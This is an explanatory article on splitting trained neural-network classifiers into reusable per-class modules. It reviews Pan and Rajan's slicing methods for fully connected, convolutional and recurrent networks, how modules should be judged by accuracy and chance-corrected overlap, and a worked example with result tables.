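# Decomposing trained classifiers into reusable per-class modules

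## What a per-class module is and how to judge one

Decomposing a trained classifier, a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, means splitting it into smaller modules that developers can reuse in another classifier or replace with better ones without retraining. Usually there is one module per class. For example, a network that recognises the ten digits becomes ten modules, each of which takes the same image as the whole network and detects whether it shows one particular digit, such as a 5. Pan and Rajan (2020) proposed the idea in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, and later studies have extended it to other kinds of network and other ways of splitting them.

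The usual evidence that a decomposition has worked is that the parts, run together, score about as well on a test set as the original classifier. This evidence is weaker than it looks, and explaining why takes some simple arithmetic and a basic picture of how a classifier works.

### How a classifier chooses a class

A classifier computes one score per class, called the logit, and picks the class with the largest logit. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with four-pixel images and three classes, cat, chicken and dog. To get the cat logit, the classifier multiplies each pixel by a number (the weight of that pixel for "cat"), adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. It does the same for chicken and dog with other weights and biases. Training adjusts all these numbers until the right class tends to have the largest logit. If the logits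 for an image are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, the classifier picks chicken. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, which here gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. It never changes the order of the scores, so it isn't needed just to pick a class.

In a classifier this simple, the classes already have separate weights. The four weights and one bias for "cat" feed only the cat logit. A hidden layer is a row of neurons between the input and the logits. In an ordinary fully connected network, every neuron in the last hidden layer feeds every logit, so the classes share the weights that lead into those neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum plus bias and then applies an activation function. The most popular one, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative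 ones with zero. A neuron at zero contributes nothing to the next layer for that input, and Pan and Rajan built their cutting procedure on this fact.

In the smallest networks in Pan and Rajan's experiments, all ten classes share about 99% of the weights. These networks have 784 input pixels, one hidden layer of 49 neurons and ten outputs, so there are 38,416 weights between the pixels and the hidden neurons and 490 between the hidden neurons and the logits. Only the 490 belong to one class each. Software engineers call this kind of sharing tangling.

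Networks for larger images mostly use convolution kernels instead, because fully connected layers would need too many weights. A fully connected layer from a 256 × 256 colour image to a 128 × 128 × 3 output would need about 9.6 billion, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. A kernel is a small block of weights that slides across the image and uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum at each position. A 5 × 5 kernel over three colour channels has 75 weights. In a one-dimensional example from MIT, the kernel (−1, 1, −1) slides along the pixels 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 and produces −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. After ReLU, only the 1 remains, where a bright pixel has dark neighbours on both sides. Many classes may use a detector like that, so classes are tangled together in convolutional networks too.

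### The idea borrowed from software

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) is the classic account of how to split a program into modules. Its example is a program that takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design has one module for each processing step, namely reading, rotating, sorting and printing. Parnas preferred a design in which each module hides one design decision from all the others. If a programmer later changes how the program packs characters into memory, every module in the conventional design needs rewriting, because every module works directly on the packed characters. In Parnas's design, only the module that stores lines needs to change.

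He listed three benefits: separate groups could work with little communication, one module could change drastically while the rest stayed as they were, and a reader could study the system one module at a time. He also noted that two programs cut in these two ways might be "substantially different even if identical in the runnable representation", because the differences lie in how people change and understand them. Running a program therefore does not reveal how modular it is. Modularity is even harder to judge in a trained neural network, because it has no source code behind the runnable version and we can inspect only the weights.

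The phrase "separation of concerns" comes from Dijkstra's *On the role of scientific thought* (1974), where it means studying one aspect of a subject in isolation while remembering that it is only one aspect. Dijkstra acknowledged that the separation might not be "perfectly possible". Pan and Rajan borrowed the term "concern" to mean the ability to recognise one class, and they say a module should hide one concern.

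They motivated the analogy with three tasks that would be trivial if digit recognition were ordinary source code:

- A developer has a network for the digits 0 to 9 and wants one that only tells 0 from 1.
- A developer has a digit network and a network for the letters A to J, and wants to read the twelve symbols of base-twelve numbers, 0 to 9 plus A and B.
- A digit network does well on everything except 5, and another network reads 5s better, so the developer wants to replace the faulty part.

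Without modules, the first two tasks require selecting a new set of labelled examples and training a new network. The third may also require changing the first network's structure to match the second's, which could worsen the first network's performance on the other nine digits.

Per-class modules are less like software modules than their shared name implies. Parnas's modules hide decisions that a designer made and may want to change, but nobody decided how a network should recognise the digit 5. His advice against dividing a program along its flowchart does fit, however. A network's closest equivalent to a flowchart is its sequence of layers, and a per-class module spans all the layers from input to output.

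### Modules, masks and composed models

Pan and Rajan call the original network the monolithic model. Each module takes the same input as the monolithic model but is a two-class classifier that separates one class from all the others. They run all the modules on the same input and combine the outputs to form a full classifier, called the composed model. If exactly one module classifies the input as its own class, the composed model predicts that class. If several do, or none, it predicts the class whose module gives the highest probability. The composed accuracy is the share of test inputs that the composed model classifies correctly.

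Later work kept this definition. Pan and Rajan's follow-up on convolutional networks, *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), again turns the section responsible for one class into a yes/no classifier, and combines modules from different models if they take inputs of the same size. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) describes the same two uses: reusing modules for a subset of the classes and replacing a weak module with a stronger one. It also points out that a single module cannot determine the most likely class, because that requires comparing scores for several classes.

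Many methods describe a module by a mask, a list with a 1 for each unit of the monolithic model that the module keeps and a 0 for each unit it does not. The units can be single weights, neurons or convolution kernels. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines the size of a module as the fraction of units it keeps. It defines the overlap of two modules as their Jaccard index, the number of units that both keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. The overlap is 1 for identical masks and 0 for modules that share no units. For example, the modules with masks 111100 and 001111 share two units and together keep all six, so their overlap is one third.

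Published overlap figures measure slightly different things. *Routing the Lottery* (2026) compares masks over all the weights its method could remove, both for the whole network and layer by layer. Pan and Rajan flattened each module's weights and biases into one array and compared the arrays. Their procedure also averages some of the weights it keeps, so their index reflects the values of the weights as well as which ones were kept.

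### The full-copy baseline

Suppose we make three complete copies of the network that gave 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, and read the first only at its cat output, the second only at chicken and the third only at dog. The scores are still 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, so the composed model answers chicken, as the original did. Each copy computes the original logits for every input, so the composed model repeats all of the original's answers, including its mistakes, and has exactly the same accuracy. Pan and Rajan's combining rule gives the same result if each copy outputs yes only when its own class's logit is higher than the other two. But each "module" is the whole network, so the overlap is 1 and there is no reduction in size.

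Lee and colleagues also note that replicating the network preserves its predictions without producing any real modularity. Their own method starts this way. Before any masking, the component for each class uses the full network to compute that class's logit and the largest of the others, and no prediction changes. Their formal test of decomposition therefore limits overlap and size as well as requiring that the predictions agree.

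If the composed model is as accurate as the original, this shows only that removing parts of the network did no harm. The result is more impressive the more the method removed. If each module keeps 95% of the network, the composed model is nearly a set of full copies, so high accuracy is to be expected.

Full copies can also do the first of Pan and Rajan's tasks without any cutting or training. Ignoring the chicken output in the example gives a working cat-or-dog classifier, with logits of 1.0 for cat and 0.3 for dog. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, here 0.7, so the probability of cat is about 67%. Ignoring eight outputs of a digit network gives a 0-or-1 classifier in the same way.

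On images of its two classes, this restricted classifier is always at least as accurate as the full network. If the true class had the largest of ten logits, it also has the larger of two, and some old errors disappear, such as a 0 that the full network mistook for a 6. Accuracy can therefore rise simply because there are fewer classes to choose from. Pan and Rajan compared their reused modules with small networks trained from scratch on the two classes, which is a sensible comparison for a developer deciding whether to retrain. Testing whether the cutting itself contributed anything would require comparing the modules with the restricted classifier.

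The other two tasks are harder because the scores come from networks that were not trained together. Adding 5 to every logit of the letter network would not change its own predictions, which depend only on differences between logits, but it could make A and B score higher than every digit when raw logits are compared across networks. Comparing probabilities only partly solves this problem. Given an image of a 7, the letter network must still spread a total probability of 1 over the letters A to J, and it may put most of that on one letter. Uncut copies of the two networks can therefore be combined into a twelve-class classifier, but its quality has to be tested by experiment. The same is true of using a second digit network only for its "5" output. In both tasks, the uncut copies are still the right comparison, and if cut modules do no better, cutting has at most reduced the size.

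### Chance overlap

Accuracy is not enough to judge a module, so its size and its overlap with other modules matter too. Overlap is easy to misread, because a value of 0.4 could mean substantial separation or substantial sharing, depending on how much two unrelated masks would overlap.

Suppose two masks each keep a fraction p of the units, chosen independently at random. Both masks keep a given unit with probability p², and at least one keeps it with probability 2p − p², so the expected overlap, the ratio of the two, is about p/(2 − p). Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved the general version, in which the two fractions may differ. They were studying whether two species occur in the same places more often than expected by chance, and they advise measuring how far an overlap departs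 from its expected value instead of its raw size. The formula also holds for masks in neural networks. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) derives it as 1/(2S − 1) for masks that keep one unit in S, and random masks generated to check the formula matched it closely.

| Fraction each mask keeps | Lowest possible overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.14 |
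| 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An overlap of 0.3 is slightly below chance for masks that keep half the network, and nearly six times chance for masks that keep a tenth. The middle column also matters, because two masks that each keep 90% of the units must share at least 80% of the network's units. That leaves almost no room below the chance value, so a method that removes so little could not show separation even if the classes were perfectly separable. Ten modules can have no units in common only if they keep, on average, at most a tenth of the network each. Low overlap is also easy to produce if accuracy does not matter, since splitting the weights at random into ten separate groups gives no overlap.

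The fewer units there are, the further a measured overlap must be from chance to be meaningful. For two random halves of the 38,906 weights in Pan and Rajan's smallest networks, the overlap has a standard deviation of about 0.003. For random halves of 49 neurons, it is about 0.08. A gap of 0.05 from chance is therefore more than 10 standard deviations for the weights but less than one for the neurons.

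The formula also assumes that every unit is equally likely to survive, which is seldom true of real methods. If half the units lie in a layer where each mask keeps 90%, and the other half in a layer where each keeps 10%, each mask still keeps half the network and chooses at random within each layer, but the expected overlap is 0.69 instead of 0.33. Comparing each layer with its own chance value removes this distortion, and layer-by-layer figures like those in *Routing the Lottery* make that possible. The comparison does not correct for weights that are useless to every class, such as those attached to corner pixels that are black in every digit image. A method that removes these weights from all ten modules raises the measured overlap above chance, even though the classes share nothing useful.

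## Slicing fully connected networks by which neurons fire

Pan and Rajan's method depends on ReLU, because deleting a ReLU neuron that does not fire for an input leaves every score for that input unchanged. If a neuron does not fire on images of a class, they take this as a sign that the class does not need it. They build each class's module from the original network in three steps, without retraining. Concern identification removes neurons that do not fire for the class. Tangling identification restores some of them so that the module can also reject other classes. Concern modularization merges the outputs for all the other classes into a single "no" output.

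### Concern identification

To build the module for the digit 5, Pan and Rajan run up to 1,000 training images of 5s through the original network, one at a time, and look at each hidden neuron's weighted sum before ReLU. If the sum is zero or negative, they set the neuron's bias and all its incoming weights to zero. They also zero its outgoing weights, except in the last hidden layer. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, and they keep its positive incoming weights but zero the negative ones.

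The cuts accumulate from image to image. A neuron that is silent for one image of a 5 permanently loses its incoming weights in this step, even if it fires for the other 999. This rule is harsh enough to remove useful neurons. For example, a neuron that detects the bar some people draw through the stem of a 7 would be good evidence for a 7, but it is removed from the module for 7 because it is silent for plain 7s. The follow-up on convolutional networks, *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, uses a milder rule for fully connected layers, removing a neuron only if it is silent for every example of the class.

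To keep the module from becoming too sparse, Pan and Rajan stop cutting once 10% or fewer of the weights between the last hidden layer and the outputs are nonzero. In their pseudocode, this limit seems never to apply, because the basic procedure never zeroes those weights. The program they ran may differ from the pseudocode, and according to the notes to their published code, that code's results will differ from the paper's.

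After this step, the module outputs "5" for every image. Pan and Rajan compare it to a program with a condition and one of its two branches deleted, so the remaining branch always runs.

### Tangling identification

The module now needs a way to recognise images that are not a 5. Pan and Rajan run images of the other nine digits through the original network, and whenever a hidden neuron fires, they restore all its original incoming weights and its bias in the module. They also restore the last-layer weights of every output to which the network assigns a probability above 0.01% for that image.

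They tried four variants:

- **Imbalance** uses 1,000 images of the module's own class and then one image of each other class.
- **Punish negatives** uses about as many images of the other classes, taken together, as of the module's own class. An extra rule in the first step removes last-layer weights leading to the other classes' outputs.
- **Negatives first** also balances the numbers but reverses the order, so that the cutting comes after the restoring.
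- **Strong edges** works like the first variant, but restores last-layer weights only for an output that receives a probability above 50%.

Even nine images can restore many neurons, because a neuron comes back if it fires for any of them. If a neuron fires for half of all images from other classes, the chance that it misses all nine is 1 in 512. If it fires for a tenth of them, the chance is only 39%. The neurons left out of the finished module are therefore mostly ones that rarely fire for other classes. This is odd for a procedure meant to isolate one class, since a neuron that fires only for 5s, but not for every 5, is among the most likely to be removed.

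### Concern modularization and the vote

At this point each module still has ten outputs. Pan and Rajan keep the output for the module's own class and replace the other nine with one "no" output, whose weights and bias are the averages of those nine. They call this channeling. In their final variant, before channeling, they also merge neurons in the last hidden layer that have no connection to the module's own class into one neuron with averaged weights.

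They classify an image by running all the modules and applying the voting rule described earlier. If exactly one module outputs yes, they choose its class. Otherwise, they choose the class whose module gives the highest probability of yes.

Averaging nine outputs looks as if it should lose information, but on uncut copies of the network it would not change a single answer. Let the original logits be z₁ to z_N, with sum S. The module for class k compares its yes score, z_k, with a no score of (S − z_k)/(N − 1), so yes leads by

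(N·z_k − S)/(N − 1).

N and S are the same for every module, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest lead and the highest probability. Any change in the composed model's predictions must therefore come from the cutting. In the earlier example, with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, the leads are −0.25, 1.55 and −1.30, so only the chicken module outputs yes.

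### A worked example

Consider a network with three pixels (left, middle and right), four hidden neurons and three classes. An image of class A has only the left pixel lit, either dimly (1, 0, 0) or brightly (2, 0, 0). An image of B is (1, 1, 0) and an image of C is (1, 0, 1). All biases are zero except that of neuron 4, which is −1. If h₁ to h₄ are the outputs of the hidden neurons, the logits are

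- A: h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄
- B: 2h₂
- C: 2h₃

The table follows the hidden weights through the first two steps of building the module for A.

| Neuron | Original weights (left, middle, right) | After concern identification | After tangling identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −2, −2 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
| 4 | 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

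The original network classifies all four images correctly. For the image of B, the left and middle pixels cancel out in neuron 1, so it does not fire. Neuron 2 outputs 2, and the logits are −2, 4 and 0.

*Concern identification* starts with the dim image of A, which makes only neuron 1 fire, so we zero the weights of the other three neurons and the two negative weights of neuron 1. The bright image also makes neuron 4 fire in the original network, but we have already zeroed its weights. If we give this module the image of B, neuron 1 outputs 2, because it has lost the weight that cancelled the left pixel. The logits are 2, 0 and 0, so the module predicts A. The image of C gives the same result.

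Tangling identification restores the weights of neurons 2 and 3 because, in the original network, the image of B makes neuron 2 fire and the image of C makes neuron 3 fire. Neurons 1 and 4 stay unchanged because neither image makes them fire. For the image of B, neurons 1 and 2 now each output 2. The logits are 0, 4 and 0, so the module no longer classifies the image as A.

In concern modularization, the no score is the average of the logits for B and C, which is h₂ + h₃. The image of B scores 0 for yes and 2 for no, so the module rejects it with 88% probability. The dim image of A has the reverse scores, so the module accepts it with the same probability.

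We can build the modules for B and C the same way, using the dim image as the example of A. Given the image of B, the module for B outputs 4 for yes and −1 for no, and the module for C outputs 0 for yes and 1 for no. Only the module for B has a higher score for yes than for no, so the composed model correctly predicts B.

All three modules keep neurons 1, 2 and 3. The module for A needs the neurons that detect B and C to reject those classes, and the other two modules need neuron 1 to reject A. The modules work, but their hidden layers differ only in the negative weights that neuron 1 lost in the module for A.

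### Results on 16 networks

Pan and Rajan trained networks with one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons each on four sets of small greyscale images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST) contains clothes, and Kuzushiji-MNIST (KMNIST) contains cursive Japanese characters. EMNIST contains handwritten letters, of which they used only A to J so that every network had ten classes. They first compared the four variants of tangling identification, then added concern modularization to the most accurate variant, strong edges. In the table, the number after each dataset is the number of hidden layers. Each cell gives composed accuracy in per cent, followed by the average overlap between modules.

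| Network | Original | Final variant | Strong edges + averaging | Strong edges | Imbalance | Negatives first | Punish negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1 | 94.91 | 94.90 (0.43) | 94.91 (0.45) | 94.91 (0.47) | 94.91 (0.47) | 23.09 (0.04) | 9.79 (0.46) |
| MNIST-2 | 98.39 | 96.82 (0.63) | 96.83 (0.63) | 96.83 (0.65) | 96.83 (0.64) | 13.09 (0.02) | 6.19 (0.64) |
| MNIST-3 | 98.47 | 96.33 (0.43) | 96.30 (0.44) | 96.30 (0.45) | 69.19 (0.44) | 96.27 (0.45) | 9.01 (0.44) |
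| MNIST-4 | 96.79 | 96.75 (0.53) | 96.79 (0.54) | 96.79 (0.55) | 96.44 (0.53) | 9.80 (0.01) | 7.50 (0.54) |
| FMNIST-1 | 85.82 | 85.85 (0.75) | 85.82 (0.76) | 85.82 (0.78) | 85.82 (0.78) | 10.72 (0.09) | 69.21 (0.78) |
| FMNIST-2 | 87.58 | 87.56 (0.63) | 87.58 (0.63) | 87.58 (0.65) | 87.58 (0.64) | 18.69 (0.14) | 9.28 (0.64) |
| FMNIST-3 | 87.09 | 87.10 (0.51) | 85.64 (0.50) | 87.09 (0.53) | 77.55 (0.52) | 9.96 (0.05) | 61.95 (0.52) |
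| FMNIST-4 | 87.79 | 87.95 (0.55) | 87.79 (0.56) | 87.79 (0.57) | 87.51 (0.56) | 10.00 (0.01) | 81.11 (0.57) |
| KMNIST-1 | 76.02 | 76.03 (0.48) | 76.02 (0.50) | 76.32 (0.51) | 64.29 (0.51) | 23.17 (0.03) | 76.32 (0.51) |
| KMNIST-2 | 83.29 | 83.29 (0.70) | 83.29 (0.72) | 82.09 (0.73) | 83.29 (0.72) | 10.00 (0.02) | 70.63 (0.72) |
| KMNIST-3 | 83.02 | 82.97 (0.47) | 83.02 (0.47) | 83.02 (0.49) | 83.02 (0.48) | 11.41 (0.01) | 42.70 (0.47) |
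| KMNIST-4 | 83.63 | 83.63 (0.54) | 83.63 (0.56) | 83.63 (0.57) | 82.89 (0.54) | 10.50 (0.01) | 39.50 (0.56) |
| EMNIST-1 | 89.00 | 89.01 (0.40) | 89.00 (0.41) | 89.00 (0.43) | 89.00 (0.43) | 13.85 (0.04) | 81.06 (0.41) |
| EMNIST-2 | 92.27 | 92.28 (0.61) | 92.27 (0.61) | 92.27 (0.62) | 92.10 (0.61) | 10.07 (0.02) | 76.89 (0.61) |
| EMNIST-3 | 92.20 | 92.16 (0.53) | 92.20 (0.54) | 92.20 (0.55) | 62.48 (0.53) | 83.84 (0.54) | 37.90 (0.53) |
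| EMNIST-4 | 91.88 | 95.33 (0.53) | 91.89 (0.54) | 91.89 (0.55) | 84.33 (0.53) | 12.38 (0.01) | 42.74 (0.54) |
| **Mean** | 89.26 | 89.25 (0.55) | 88.94 (0.55) | 88.97 (0.57) | 83.58 (0.56) | 22.93 (0.09) | 45.11 (0.56) |

The final variant lost only 0.01 percentage points on average, and it matched or beat the original in 9 of the 16 networks. The average loss would be slightly larger without EMNIST-4, which gained 3.45 points for reasons Pan and Rajan do not explain. The other 15 networks lost 0.24 points on average, mostly because MNIST-2 and MNIST-3 fell by 1.57 and 2.14 points.

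The negatives-first variant produced by far the least overlap and the lowest accuracy, 22.93% on average, where guessing would give 10%. Pan and Rajan attribute the low accuracy to the class's own images, which come last and undo the connections needed to reject other classes. Most of the modules could again only give positive answers. The two exceptions, MNIST-3 and EMNIST-3, reached 96.27% and 83.84%, but their modules overlapped by 0.45 and 0.54, about as much as under the other variants. Pan and Rajan found that some of the connections for other classes had survived in these two.

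Among the 96 combinations of network and variant, every one with an overlap below 0.4 has an accuracy below 24%. But high overlap does not guarantee high accuracy. The "punish negatives" variant has the same average overlap as "imbalance", 0.56, but only about half its accuracy. This is probably because its extra rule acts on the last layer, which holds only about 1% of the weights. Damage there can ruin the predictions while barely changing an overlap computed over the whole network.

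The table does not show that accurate modules have to overlap this much. It has no results between overlaps of 0.14 and 0.40, so we cannot tell where accuracy begins to fail. All six variants choose neurons in much the same way, and a better method might find modules that are both accurate and distinct. The low overlap under negatives first may not reflect separation between classes. Modules that keep very little of a network will overlap very little, and Pan and Rajan do not report how much these modules kept.

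### How much the cutting achieved

A full copy of the network would lose no accuracy, so the final variant's accuracy has to be weighed against how much it removed. In the nine networks where accuracy held or improved, Pan and Rajan found that an average of 33.79% of a module's weights were zero, so the modules still kept about two thirds of the network.

They also behave very much like full copies. With strong edges, 11 of the 16 composed models match the original's accuracy to two decimal places, which means the same number of correct answers on test sets of 8,000 or 10,000 images. The answers themselves could still differ, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, two models can have similar accuracy and divide the inputs between classes differently. But 11 exact ties would be unlikely if the cutting had changed many predictions. Averaging the outputs also left accuracy unchanged in 13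 of the 16 networks, which is what the algebra implies for uncut copies.

The overlap between modules shows no sign of separation by class. Two random masks that each keep 66% of the weights would overlap by about 0.49, and the modules in those nine networks overlap by 0.56 on average, slightly more than chance. The comparison is rough, because averaging gives some weights different values in different modules, which lowers Pan and Rajan's index. Small differences from chance also mean little, because the method mostly removes or restores all of a neuron's incoming weights together, and a network with one hidden layer has only 49 neurons to choose among.

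Researchers disagree on whether low overlap between modules is desirable. Pan and Rajan treat it as a sign that the concerns are less tangled. Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, reprint some of the same figures as a baseline but count higher overlap as better, because modules that share weights take up less space when combined. That makes sense for developers who want a small classifier, but it does not help those who want to change one class without touching the others.

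Pan and Rajan compare the variants only with each other and with the original network. A control with random cuts would have made the accuracy figures easier to interpret. They could have removed a third of the weights at random from each copy, again by whole neurons, and put the copies through the same vote. If those modules had done as well, the high accuracy would show only that the networks had more capacity than they needed. Much worse results would show that firing is a useful guide to which neurons a module can lose, but not that the remaining parts belong to one class.

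The 2020 paper won a distinguished paper award from ACM SIGSOFT, a professional society for software engineering. In April 2026 a summary from the authors' lab, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), said the paper showed that decomposition is "possible at all". Judged on cutting and reassembling alone, that description is fair only if "decomposition" means making ten reduced copies that together still classify well. Pan and Rajan tested separately whether a module is useful without the other nine, by reusing and replacing modules.

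The reduction also saves no space or computation by itself. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, note that setting weights to zero leaves a module's weight matrices as large as the original network's. Ten such modules store about ten times as many numbers as the original network, and running them one after another takes about ten times as much computation. Saving space or computation requires deleting whole units and shrinking the matrices.

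Relying on which neurons fire ties a method to particular activation functions. Incite, the tool presented in *Decomposition of Deep Neural Networks into Modules via Mutation Analysis* (Ghanbari, 2024), instead alters neurons and measures how much each output changes. It keeps the neurons that contribute most to a given output and deletes the rest. On classifiers, it lost 3.44% accuracy on average and made modules 1.89 times smaller than the original network, but the modules overlapped by 72%. Random modules of that size, about 53% of the network, would overlap by only 36%. Choosing neurons by their effect on one class's output still selected many of the same neurons for every class.

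## Slicing convolutional and recurrent networks

Pan and Rajan's 2020 procedure disables a neuron by deleting the weights that lead into it. This is safe in a fully connected network, where each weight leads into only one neuron. A convolutional network, however, uses the same kernel at every position in an image, and a recurrent network uses the same weights for every word in a sentence. Deleting a weight that is unnecessary at one position or for one word also deletes it for all the others.

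In the earlier example, the kernel (−1, 1, −1) gives eight outputs along the pixels 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, and only the sixth is positive. The first output is inactive, so the 2020 rule sets its three incoming weights to zero. But those three weights are the whole kernel, so the sixth output becomes zero too, and the kernel no longer detects anything in any image.

### Listing silent positions

In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, presented at a software-engineering conference in May 2022, Pan and Rajan leave every kernel intact and keep a list of output positions to set to zero. To build the module for a class, they run training images of that class through the network. For the first image, they list every position where a convolutional layer's output is zero or less. They remove a position from the list if its output is positive for any later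 image. Whenever the module runs, it sets the remaining positions to zero.

In the example, every position except the sixth is on the list after the first image. If the isolated bright pixel is one place further right in the next image, the seventh output is positive, so the seventh position comes off the list. The sixth stays off because its output has already been positive once.

This rule is much more cautious than the one from 2020. A position that fires for one image in 200 has less than a 1% chance of never firing across 1,000 images. Where ReLU directly follows the convolution, switching off the listed positions also changes nothing for the images used to make the list.

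In a ResNet, the type of network in Pan and Rajan's experiments, ReLU does not always directly follow a convolution. Each block adds the output of its last convolution to the block's input, then applies ReLU to the sum. A negative output from that convolution lowers the sum, so replacing it with zero changes the result. Pan and Rajan's pseudocode checks for silent positions before this addition, which may explain some of the accuracy they lost.

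Pan and Rajan then restore positions that the module needs for recognising other classes. For this step, they use about as many images from the other classes in total as from the module's own class. With 200 classes and 1,000 images of the module's own class, they would use about five images from each of the other 199. Any position still on the list for removal has therefore been inactive for the module's own class and for a broad sample of the others. Many such positions may be inactive for almost every image, and removing those would not show what one class needs. Pan and Rajan do not report how many positions are removed from every module.

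### Tracing irrelevant units backwards

As in 2020, they average the outputs for all the other classes into a single "no" output. They then work backwards from the outputs to find more units to remove. In the last hidden layer, they aim to drop neurons that contribute only to the "no" output, using a cut-off of 0.5 to decide which weights count. The signs in their printed pseudocode seem to be reversed, since it selects for removal the neurons with a strongly positive weight to "yes" and a strongly negative weight to "no", which are the best evidence for the class.

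They repeat the search through the earlier fully connected layers and carry the result back to the last convolution. If a 2 × 2 pooling layer lies in between, each unit removed after it corresponds to four positions before it, because pooling merges each block of four positions into one. If the network adds the outputs of two convolutions, they update the lists for both.

Going further back is harder because each position in the input to a convolution feeds several outputs. With the three-pixel kernel, the fourth pixel feeds the second, third and fourth outputs, so it is irrelevant only if all three are on the list. Pan and Rajan first record which outputs each input position feeds. They then work backwards, removing an input position only when they have already removed every output it feeds. This condition is demanding because, in a layer with sixteen 3 × 3 kernels, a position away from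 the edges feeds 144 outputs.

### Results on nine ResNets

Pan and Rajan trained ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-56, which have 21, 33 and 57 convolutional layers, on three sets of small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, CIFAR-100 has 100, and the third set, a subset of ImageNet, has 200. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, with the Jaccard index in brackets.

| Dataset and network | Original | No backtracking | Backtracking to last convolution | Backtracking to input |
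|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 87.1 | 86.9 (0.75) | 87.0 (0.75) | 86.8 (0.75) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 85.3 | 78.4 (0.51) | 78.6 (0.51) | 78.4 (0.51) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 86.7 | 84.0 (0.41) | 84.5 (0.41) | 84.0 (0.41) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 46.3 | 45.6 (0.63) | 45.6 (0.63) | 45.6 (0.63) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 44.5 | 41.2 (0.52) | 41.2 (0.52) | 41.2 (0.52) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 45.7 | 44.9 (0.68) | 44.9 (0.68) | 44.9 (0.69) |
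| ImageNet subset, ResNet-20 | 33.2 | 29.6 (0.43) | 32.6 (0.75) | 32.6 (0.75) |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-32 | 31.8 | 21.0 (0.33) | 31.5 (0.72) | 31.5 (0.72) |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-56 | 32.1 | 30.0 (0.30) | 31.0 (0.71) | 31.0 (0.71) |

Backtracking to the last convolution lost the least accuracy, 1.77 points on average, so Pan and Rajan used the resulting modules in their reuse and replacement experiments. ResNet-32 lost 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while the other seven networks lost 0.8 on average. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring ones, fell by 0.85 points.

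The Jaccard index here averages 0.63 for the chosen variant and compares each module with the original network, whereas the 2020 index compares modules with one another. If a module is simply a part of the original, its index is the fraction of the original that it keeps, so the average module would keep 63% of the network. The Jaccard index between two modules of that size could be anything from 0.26 to 1, and would be about 0.46 if their parts were chosen at random. The 2022 results therefore do not show whether modules for different classes kept different parts.

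On the ImageNet subset, the index more than doubled with backtracking in two of the three networks and rose from 0.43 to 0.75 in the third, although backtracking should make modules smaller. Pan and Rajan do not explain this increase. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points on those three networks, compared with 0.1 on the other six. Almost all of the chosen variant's advantage therefore comes from networks whose modules became more like full copies.

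The original networks were weak, reaching at best 46.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 33.2% on the ImageNet subset. Pan and Rajan left out batch normalisation to save time. This type of layer rescales values inside a network and makes deep networks easier to train. ResNet-20 did better than both deeper networks on all three datasets, which suggests the deeper ones had trained poorly.

Accuracy is also a less sensitive test when the original networks are weak. The best network for the ImageNet subset misclassified about 6,700 of the 10,000 test images, and if slicing changed one wrong answer to another, the accuracy of the composed modules would stay the same.

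The position lists are also slow to apply, at least in the published program. When Qi and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-10 test set, the original network took 2.2 seconds and the ten modules took 4,542.6 seconds, about 2,065 times as long. Running ten full-sized modules in turn accounts for a factor of about ten. The rest comes mostly from setting the listed positions to zero, which a faster program could do by multiplying each layer's output by a stored mask.

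### Weights that repeat over time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest kind, the hidden state after step t is

h_t = tanh(W·x_t + U·h_(t−1) + b),

where x_t is the current item and tanh squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. The weights W and U and the bias b are the same at every step. LSTM and GRU networks add gates, further sets of weights that control how much of the old state to keep.

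Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, adapted the three-step procedure to all three kinds. They needed a new way to choose neurons because tanh rarely outputs exactly zero. They ran examples of the module's class and of the other classes through the network, discarded outliers, and averaged the absolute value of each neuron's output over each group. They used absolute values because an output of −1 carries as much information as +1. In a module for verbs, a neuron that averages 0.6 for verbs and 0.3 for other words stays, while one that averages 0.2 for verbs and 0.5 for other words is a candidate for removal.

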